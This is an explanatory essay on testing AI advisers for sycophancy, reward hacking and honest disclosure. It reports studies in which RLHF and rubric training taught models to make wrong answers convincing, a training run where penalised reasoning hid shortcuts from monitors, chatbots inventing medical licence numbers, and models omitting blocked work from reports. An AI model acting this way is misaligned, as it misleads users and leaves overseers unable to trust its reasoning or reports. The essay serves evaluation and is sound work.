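For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and no advice, which gives some support for using the chatbot. Someone who already has sound professional advice has more to lose, as Dela Torre allegedly did when ChatGPT endorsed her suspicions about her lawyer's letter.

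### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers often mean different things by sycophancy. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of the experts called it a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed widely about how sycophantic 24 specific behaviours were. They gave the highest average rating to dropping a correct answer after the user objects. They also considered selecting evidence that favours the user's opinion sycophantic, but their ratings were close to neutral for subtler behaviour towards the user as a person, such as a deferential tone.

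These differences affect which models look safe. The SycEval benchmark, which measures whether models give in when users dispute facts, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation and acceptance of the user's framing, so a company could truthfully advertise either result.

Someone vetting professional advice needs to know whether the assessment of the case changes with what the user wants to hear. *Pander Score* (2026) has a suitable definition: a model panders when its support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent view more than any new evidence from the user justifies. By this definition, a doctor or chatbot can deliver bad news kindly without pandering. Leaving out an unfavourable court decision because the user seems hopeful would count as pandering if it made the user's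 claim look stronger. Tests can easily miss such omissions. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models that openly adopt a user's factual error, and only 11 covered models that leave one uncorrected.

### The preference-sensitivity test

In *Designed to Agree*, published by Stanford Law School, Kahana proposes testing a system by changing what the user seems to want while keeping the facts the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI testing, recommends using questions with known answers and scoring agreement and correctness separately. A test that combines these ideas could go as follows:

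1. Write a case with a known answer. For example, a user has signed a release that clearly covers their claim, and a panel of lawyers agrees that it binds them.
2. Ask the system neutrally whether the release binds the user. Repeat this many times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Ask again with the same facts, but add a wish, such as "I'm really hoping I can still sue."
4. Return to the neutral wording and change a material fact, so that the user never signed the release.
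5. Add the wish to the changed case.
6. Repeat the test in long conversations where the user keeps expressing the wish without adding any facts.

Besides the system's conclusion, testers should compare its confidence, the authorities it cites, its treatment of unfavourable law and the action it recommends. They should also ask on behalf of someone who wants the opposite answer, such as the insurer that wants to enforce the release.

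The table gives invented results for four systems. Each figure is the share of trials in which the system says "the release binds you":

| System | Signed, neutral | Signed, hopes to sue | Not signed, neutral | Not signed, hopes to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 92% | 74% | 10% | 4% |
| Independent | 92% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Reflexively disagrees | 92% | 99% | 10% | 55% |
| Always refuses to answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

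The sycophantic system's advice depends strongly on the facts, since it tells users they are bound 82 percentage points less often when they have not signed the release. But it also tells them this 18 points less often when they merely express a hope. Among 1,000 hopeful users who had signed, it would fail to tell 260 that they were bound, compared with 80 if it had ignored their hopes.

A developer might try to fix this by training the system to resist users' wishes. That could produce the system in the third row, which almost never gives false hope to people who have signed. However, it wrongly tells 55% of hopeful people who never signed that the release binds them, and they may abandon good claims. Its answers still depend on what the user wants, but they now tend to err in the opposite direction.

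A system that always refuses is unaffected by what the user wants to hear, so a test that measured only that influence would give it a perfect score. But its response also stays the same whether or not the user signed. Kahana therefore counts a refusal as an answer when scoring how well a system responds to the facts. Refusing may be right when a question is too risky for the system to settle, but it is not evidence of independent judgement.

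Many trials are necessary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. With 200 trials of each version, the 18-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the wish would clearly have had an effect. With 20 trials of each, the margin would be about 23 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Testers also need many different cases, since they would learn little about how the system handles wills or tax from 200 trials about a single release.

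Long conversations matter because small chances of giving in add up. A system with a 5% chance of abandoning a correct answer each time the user objects has a 40% chance of doing so at least once over ten objections. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others. To separate the effect of pressure from that of length, testers should include equally long conversations in which the user asks neutral questions.

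A developer should decide in advance how much users' wishes may affect the advice, and should not release a model that exceeds that limit. Users can run a rough version of the test themselves. A tenant, for example, could ask a chatbot about the lease without revealing which answer they want, then ask again in a new conversation as if they were the landlord. If the two answers conflict, the tenant should not rely on either without checking further. Even matching answers could both be wrong, because a chatbot can make mistakes that have nothing to do with what the user wants to hear.

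### How human professionals compare

Human professionals also have reason to please their clients, who can take their business elsewhere. Cheng and Reshidi cite Canice Prendergast's 1993 work on a similar pressure, which showed that people have an incentive to conform to the opinion of an evaluator who judges their performance subjectively. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbots with paid professionals, so their results do not show whether chatbots or professionals are more likely to tell clients what they want to hear. A professional who does so at least risks a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

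Clients can also get the answer they want by consulting one expert after another until one gives it. Litigants have done this, known as expert shopping, since the nineteenth century. It can work even if every expert is honest. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly supporting the client, a client who consults ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one who does.

Courts have some defences against litigants who shop for a favourable expert. In Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon (2011), the English Court of Appeal held that a claimant who wanted to replace his medical expert could do so only if he disclosed the first expert's report. Each new opinion may also take weeks and require another fee, which discourages shopping around.

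A chatbot user can start ten new conversations in a few minutes for free. If the conversations are statistically independent, the invented figures for someone who signed the release imply that, even with the independent system, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the ten answers would not say the release was binding. With the sycophantic system and a hopeful user, the chance is 95%. The user can then show the favourable answer to a friend or relative without mentioning the other nine.

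## Testing whether training has made wrong answers look right

Training can also make a wrong answer persuasive to someone who has no preferred conclusion. Suppose an executor with no preference asks a chatbot which of two tax forms to file for an estate. The chatbot can't please them by favoring either form, but an answer that names a form, cites a regulation and explains the choice will look more expert than one that says the choice depends on a date the executor hasn't given. A model can learn through reward hacking to produce those features without getting better at choosing the form.

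### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring an answer:

- True correctness is what the developer actually wants. Experts with plenty of time can often establish it, but they cost too much to grade every answer in training.
- Human approval is whether an individual reviewer, usually short of time, judges the answer to be right. Reviewers miss subtle errors and sometimes approve flawed answers because they are long or assertive.
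- The training proxy is an automatic score that stands in for human approval, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. In RLHF it usually comes from a reward model.

Training raises the model's score on the proxy. Approval tends to rise too, because the proxy imitates reviewers, but correctness may not. Suppose the model picks the right form 60% of the time and lacks the knowledge to do better. When it writes plainly, reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, which is 64% of all its answers. When it adds citations and confident reasoning, they approve 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which is 82% of the total. A reward model trained on these reviewers' judgments will score the second style higher, so training will favour it. Approval then rises by 18 percentage points, while the model still picks the wrong form 40% of the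 time.

### What happened to reviewers

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, an average of 34.

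The researchers used two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

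The researchers then hired people to judge the models' work on 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after training. For reading, 35 reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

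Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups, but reviewers approved more answers and made more mistakes:

| Task and training proxy | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
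| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions. In the first row, reviewers accepted 58.5% of the trained model's wrong answers, more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

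Reviewers on the reading task used their full three minutes in both conditions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Models trained directly on true correctness instead of the proxy became more accurate, and they misled reviewers far less often when their answers were wrong, which suggests that the proxy caused the result.

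These models were small even by the standards of 2024, and the reviewers were not licensed professionals working in their own field. The false positive rates could be quite different if a solicitor spent an hour reviewing a current chatbot's answer. The evidence that training can make wrong answers look right is harder to dismiss, because nobody had told the models to mislead anyone and one of the proxies came from a widely used source of human preferences.

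### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more plausible. Before training, some were irrelevant or nonsensical. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model supported the wrong answer with invented quotations about economic gains, including $16 billion a year for the United States. A reviewer agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

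The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is harder to catch than invented evidence, because a reviewer who looks up the quotation will find it. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, it usually defended one answer throughout, and its errors of reasoning were subtler.

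Something similar happened with the programs. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test that a reviewer wrote, although training had never included those tests. They had fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers looked for first, and their tangled structure made mistakes hard to find by reading the code. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but the reviewer could easily find only the original's error.

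Busy people decide which advice to doubt by looking for contradictions, irrelevant citations and careless slips. Training removed many of these warning signs without correcting the errors in the advice.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose a firm has someone review 1,000 AI answers before they go to clients. Half of the answers are wrong, and the reviewer approves 80% of the right ones. If the reviewer also approves 41.0% of the wrong ones (the false positive rate), the clients receive 400 right answers and 205 wrong ones, so about 34% of the approved answers are wrong. If the false positive rate is 65.1%, the reviewer approves about 326 wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises to about 45%.

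The firm's approval rate has risen from about 61% to 73% only because the reviewer now approves more wrong answers, though the rise looks like progress. If training also made right answers more convincing, so that the reviewer approved 90% of them, about 42% of approved answers would still be wrong.

A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes for the reviewer to miss. If only 10% of its answers were wrong, the same change in the false positive rate would raise the wrong share of approved answers from 5.4% to 8.3%. The client would be much safer than with the less accurate system, but the reviewer would catch a smaller fraction of the remaining errors.

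### Models graded against checklists

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Another language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, but it is still a proxy for the quality of the answer.

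In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that rubric training can go wrong in two ways. One is that the judge sometimes gives credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three leading models from different companies re-mark the answers. When the weak judge gave the model credit for medical criteria it had not previously earned, all three re-markers rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

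Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim the answer never made, or gave credit just for mentioning the right topic. Such a judge might mark "states the deadline and when it starts to run" as met for a legal answer that gives only the deadline.

The other problem, which arises even when the judge marks correctly, is that the rubric leaves out something important. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

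Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being accurate or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should mention. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion requiring the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy with a stock disclaimer. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubrics to test its effect.

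*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment that did change how the points added up. It scored medical answers for coverage, using the kind of detailed checklist used in training, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

| Model (Qwen3-4B) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
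| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on the usual sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a reward simply adds up points, a reminder to drink water can score as much as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and it is much easier to produce. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 of the model's answers to see how the score changed. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. In reply to "My baby has a fever", a model trained on this reward wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria.

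Cutting the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so length was not the main problem. Appropriateness improved when the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group and avoided a specified serious failure. It still remained well below the untrained model's, though that model had scored well partly because its cautious answers omitted most of what the checklists required.

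Language models scored the answers in both studies, so clinicians might see smaller or larger losses. Rubric training also isn't harmful for every task. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks.

These training experiments did not cover law or finance, but researchers have written rubrics for both fields, and the same incentive could easily arise there. A legal answer could earn points for discussing time limits, costs and mediation while overlooking the signed release that ends the case. A judge model would have trouble detecting the omission unless the rubric mentioned the release.

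### Whether expert-written rubrics help

Having doctors edit the rubrics seems to help. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared training on model-drafted medical rubrics with training on versions that doctors had corrected, and the corrected versions produced better results. According to the paper, the doctors reduced reward hacking by removing ambiguity and fixing badly specified criteria.

However, part of the evidence is a higher score on HealthBench, a medical test that also uses rubrics. Physicians wrote those rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of their weight rewards an answer for including something, compared with 90.2% in the machine-generated rubrics. The physicians' rubrics are better balanced, but a model could still gain a lot by saying more. Experts may therefore be most useful for deciding which omissions should fail an answer outright and which statements would make it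 dangerous.

Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit, whoever writes them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the checklist keeps changing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show when a model starts to exploit them, because reward hacking in ordinary training is often subtle and involves several biases at once.

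### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as trying to pass the grader's tests instead of solving the problem.

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens to this reasoning when training acts on it directly. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, the language of reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning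 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of training any production model.

Users can check a model's stated reasons against the documents it cites, but those reasons are weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A model may write "I have taken your kidney disease into account" only because graders liked such phrases during training. An evaluator can test the claim by removing the kidney disease from the question and checking whether the recommended painkiller changes.

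Human experts also sometimes give reasons other than their real ones. But a doctor who records an examination that never took place risks losing their licence, and a barrister can question them about it under oath. In Google's run, by contrast, the model was penalised less when it did not mention the shortcut.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but a model whose training rewarded polish can still give a polished wrong answer by mistake, without cheating.

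### Checks for a buyer or evaluator

Someone choosing an AI adviser can run several checks without access to its training:

1. Have qualified experts grade a sample of answers with no time limit. They should settle on the right answer from the facts before they read the system's argument, so that the argument cannot sway them.
2. Check the sources. The grader should confirm that each one exists and supports the claim, then read the surrounding text for anything unfavourable that the answer left out. Looking up the quotation alone would miss the selective evidence that Wen and colleagues found.
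3. Compare approval with correctness. Ordinary reviewers should judge the same answers under normal working conditions. The evaluator can then calculate how many of the wrong answers they approved, and repeat the exercise whenever the developer updates the model.
4. Fail any answer that misses or buries the decisive point, however many other useful things it contains.
5. If a model does the grading, have a stronger one from another company grade the same answers. *Rubric Dropout* measures both the gap between two such judges' scores and the share of criteria that only the first accepts. The stronger judge can be wrong too, so experts should check some of its marks.

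The third check needs many wrong answers. With 100 from each version of a system, a rise in the false positive rate from 41% to 65% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the evaluator could be confident that the rate had risen. With 20 from each, the margin would be about 30 points, which is larger than the 24-point rise. A system that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 2,000 questions to produce 100 wrong answers, so the evaluator should choose difficult questions.

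An easier test would be to instruct the system to argue for wrong answers and see whether reviewers notice, but the results might not carry over to its ordinary mistakes. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It was almost perfect when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write such programs, but did little better than chance on wrong programs that ordinary training had made convincing.

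## Telling users what the system is and where its limits lie

Few users can run checks like these, so most depend on what an AI system discloses. Before acting on an answer, a user needs to know that the adviser is an AI, that it has no licence, how likely the answer is to be correct, and which facts or checks are missing. Designers can disclose each of these well or badly. Suppose someone asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee? I'm on blood pressure tablets."

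| What the user needs to know | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is an AI | A small "AI-generated" label at the bottom of the page | "You're talking to an AI system, not a doctor or pharmacist." |
| It holds no licence | "This is not medical advice." | "I hold no medical licence, and nobody who holds one has checked this answer." |
| How sure it is | "AI can make mistakes." | "I'm sure that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys when people take it with some blood pressure tablets. I don't know whether yours is one of them." |
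| What is missing | "Everyone is different, so consult your doctor." | "I need the name of your tablets, your age, and whether you've ever had kidney disease or a stomach ulcer. I haven't checked your other medicines." |

The disclaimer "This is not medical advice" may be false. If the system tells a user to take two tablets three times a day, it has made a recommendation about that person's case, with or without the disclaimer.

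A designer can write one statement that the system is an AI and has no licence, and show it to every user. Statements about confidence and missing facts are much harder to get right because they have to change with the question, but they are the only ones that can help a user tell a good answer from a bad one.

### How disclaimers have changed

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted responses that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of responses with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

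These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure depends heavily on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers 57.2% of the time. The other eight models from that year averaged about 1%, so most developers' models had largely stopped giving disclaimers by then.

Disclaimers were rare even where a mistake could be dangerous. Across all years and models, they appeared in 2.5% of responses about drug safety and interactions, such as the ibuprofen question, and in 4.8% of responses about emergencies.

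The researchers also asked models to interpret X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but this conflicts with their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. The average for the four models from 2025 is about 10%, which is still a decline but a much smaller one.

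Models still very often advise users to see a doctor, advice that Sharma and colleagues did not count. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 responses, 97% indicated that the user should consult a medical professional. The two findings are compatible, because a response can include a referral to a doctor without a disclaimer that the model isn't one.

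The models in that study gave more urgent advice when the symptoms were more serious. However, three of the four told users to see a professional, without conditions, in 88% or 89% of responses. The reviewers had judged that 34% of the questions could wait or needed only self-care, so many people with minor complaints must have received the same advice as people who needed an appointment.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger study that covers newer models but only mental health. It collected 35,055 responses from 41 models to questions from clinicians, caregivers and patients. About 85% of the responses recommended a professional, and 11% carried a medical or AI disclaimer, with no clear trend between generations of models. Disclaimers were always more common in mental health, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had included them in 80.7% of its responses, so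 the 11% is not evidence that they have recovered since 2025.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why disclaimers declined. Among models that interpret images, Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurate ones gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, so one need not have caused the other. The researchers want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the case. Whether such disclaimers would protect readers depends on how they respond to them.

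### What labels do to readers

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a label from the effect of the text beneath it. In an online survey, 142 people read answers to health questions that either human professionals or GPT-4 had written. Each answer carried a label naming a professional or an AI as its source, and half the labels were false. Participants rated their trust in each answer out of five:

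| Actual source | Labelled "human professional" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

The AI label lowered trust by about 0.22 points on average (an effect size of 0.39). The actual source made a smaller difference, with GPT-4's answers trusted 0.08 points more (an effect size of 0.14). Even with the AI label, people trusted the answers quite a lot.

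The label also lowered trust in the professionals' answers, so it made readers warier but did not help them judge the answers better. It might help people reject wrong answers, but this survey could not test that, because the researchers had compared GPT-4's answers with the professionals' and discarded any that seemed harmful. About 91% of the participants were under 35, and older patients may react differently.

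In finance, the style of the advice seems to matter at least as much as the label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) compared advice on eight personal-finance problems, written in three styles: neutral and analytical, like an AI assistant's; structured and based on principles, like a certified financial planner's; and informal and based on experience, like a post in an online forum. All three versions gave the same facts, figures and recommendation. The 285 American participants saw the advice with correct labels, wrong labels or no labels.

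Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. The differences ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. Among people who saw no labels, the planner's style still scored higher on eight measures.

Correct labels changed little, but wrong ones made AI-style advice look better. When the advice was labeled as coming from a planner or a forum, people rated its overall quality 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label. They also rated its fit to the person's situation 0.42 standard deviations higher. However, a correct label raised the fit rating by 0.40, so the improvement in fit may have little to do with deception.

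The recommendations were identical, so people who preferred the planner's version were responding to its style rather than to better advice. Kapadia and colleagues suggest that AI systems could partly close the gap by writing more like experts. That would be risky for a system whose accuracy nobody has established, because the style would also make its wrong answers more convincing. They also suggest showing the assumptions and calculations behind the advice so that people can check them, which is safer.

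Neither study observed anyone making a real decision. An AI label can also lower trust without reducing influence, as it did in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues. An accurate label is still worth having because people are entitled to know what they are dealing with, but this evidence gives little reason to expect that it will stop them from following bad advice.

### Whether a general warning only shifts blame

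There is little good evidence that warnings such as "this may be inaccurate" change what people do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, health and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. People rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold type, 3.26 for the banner and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The differences were not statistically significant, and the ratings are an unreliable measure of influence because people reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there.

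Some participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". The effect is plausible, since people often trust an adviser who admits to limits, but a few comments in a small survey cannot show how common it is.

Even a warning that reduces reliance could leave users worse off. Suppose 1,000 people each get an answer, 900 of the answers are right, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow any answer. Then 10 fewer people will follow wrong answers and 90 fewer will follow right ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if the harm from following a wrong answer were more than nine times the benefit of following a right one. That may be true of advice about chest pain but probably isn't true of advice about a sore throat.

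The company, by contrast, benefits from the warning in either case, because it can say that it told users not to rely on the answer. Heller's disclaimer likewise protected the bank without making its credit reference more accurate. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of a health chatbot, notes that such safeguards are meant both to protect users and to limit developers' legal exposure. The chatbot attached warnings to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics.

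The same study sent patients' opening messages to six widely used language models. The share of medication recommendations that came without reservations ranged from 10% to 56%, and varied even between models from the same developer. Models replying to the same patients should have agreed more closely if their warnings reflected only medical risk, so some of the caution must come from how each developer built and trained its model.

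A company could test whether its warning protects users by showing it to a random half of them in a trial that includes some wrong answers. If the warning works, people who see it will follow fewer of the wrong answers than people who don't, and nearly as many of the right ones. If the warning doesn't change how often people follow either kind of answer, its only effect is on the company's position in a later dispute.

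### Stating confidence and missing facts

Stating a system's confidence in each answer can work better than a general warning if the confidence is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, two systems might each answer 300 medical questions and get 60 wrong. One attaches 80% confidence to every answer, which is accurate on average but doesn't show users which answers to doubt. The other attaches 95% confidence to 200 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and 50% confidence to the remaining 100, of which 50 are wrong.

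Suppose a doctor has time to check 100 of the answers and corrects every mistake in them. With the system that always says 80%, the doctor has to pick answers at random and will find about 20 of the 60 mistakes, leaving about 40. With the other system, which is equally accurate, the doctor can check the 100 doubtful answers and find 50 mistakes, leaving 10.

A model's stated confidence helps users only if it matches how often the model is right, and a model may learn to write "95% sure" just because raters reward certainty. A tester can check by collecting a few hundred answers with the same stated confidence and counting how many are right. Users can't do this, because they seldom find out whether earlier answers were correct.

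Testers should also check phrases such as "probably" and "I'm fairly confident", which readers may interpret differently. The stated confidence should apply to the part of the answer the user will act on. In the ibuprofen example, a statement about the general risk can be almost certainly correct even when the system has no basis for saying whether this person may take the drug.

Missing facts can make a sound general answer dangerous. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analysed 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. About one response in five was high-risk when judged in isolation. The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, to roughly one in three, when the assessment included what the user had revealed earlier. For example, an answer recommending ibuprofen might look harmless until a reader learns that the user had mentioned kidney disease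 the week before.

In such cases the user had already supplied the decisive fact, so a request to "provide all relevant information" would not have helped. The answer should state which of the user's facts it relies on. "This assumes that your kidneys are healthy" gives someone with kidney disease an obvious reason to object, whereas "consult your doctor if you have any concerns" does not.

### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

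Some chatbots claim to be licensed professionals instead of telling users what they are. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters created by users. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

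The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

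Pennsylvania relies on its Medical Practice Act, which prohibits unlicensed people from practising medicine or offering to. The Act allows a court to stop them without proof that they have injured anyone, so the state does not have to prove causation, which many negligence claimants fail to do. The state also wants a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues.

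Character.AI would not discuss the lawsuit, but a spokesperson quoted in Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) said that the characters are fictional and intended for entertainment. The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers and that the company tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice.

These disclaimers count in the company's favour, because users of a role-playing site who read that everything is fiction have been told the truth. But a user who asks "are you licensed in Pennsylvania?" wants a fact, and Emilie's reply contradicted the notice on the same screen. The reply answered the user's own question and included a licence number, so the user could easily believe it over a standard notice that appears in every chat.

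*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Those on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made Talkie character with more than 1,300 followers, gave the number "12345". In the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed.

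Some of these chatbots made their claims only after prompting. The Replika character at first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. A user who has just written a character's instructions is unlikely to be fooled, but someone who finds a ready-made doctor character through a search could be. Neither the state nor White measured how many users believed the claims.

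Kindroid explained that its model invents a licence number as it would any other detail that suits the role, and that it cannot consult the state's register. This explanation is probably accurate, but it does not excuse the result. The company could make its characters drop the role whenever a user asks about qualifications, which requires no access to a register.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The law covers how a system works as well as how a company advertises it, but it applies only to health care, so it would not cover a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer.

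Other states have gone further on mental health. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in March 2026 that would require chatbots to remind users frequently that they are not talking to a person. Such reminders would add little to the notices Character.AI says it already displays, and would not by themselves stop a character from inventing a licence.

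### Whether models disclose their own failures

An honest answer should also mention anything that went wrong while the system was preparing it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, in two tests, its new GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. The models scored about the same as their predecessor on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and the company says that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

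An omission of this kind could be serious in professional advice. Suppose a patient uploads kidney test results with the question about ibuprofen, and the system cannot open the file. If it recommends the drug without mentioning this, the patient will naturally assume that the results were fine. Reading the answer more carefully won't reveal the omission, because nothing in the answer is visibly wrong.

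Developers should be careful how they train this behaviour. If graders mark a model down for admitting that a file would not open, they may teach it to leave this out, much as the penalty in Google's training run taught a model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

The software surrounding the model can report some failures without relying on the model's own account. It records which files opened, which searches returned results and which calculations ran, and it can display that record next to the answer. The user would then see "Kidney results: could not open" even if the model didn't mention it. A buyer can test for omissions by attaching unreadable files to a few hundred questions and counting how many answers mention the problem.

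## Bringing in a qualified expert

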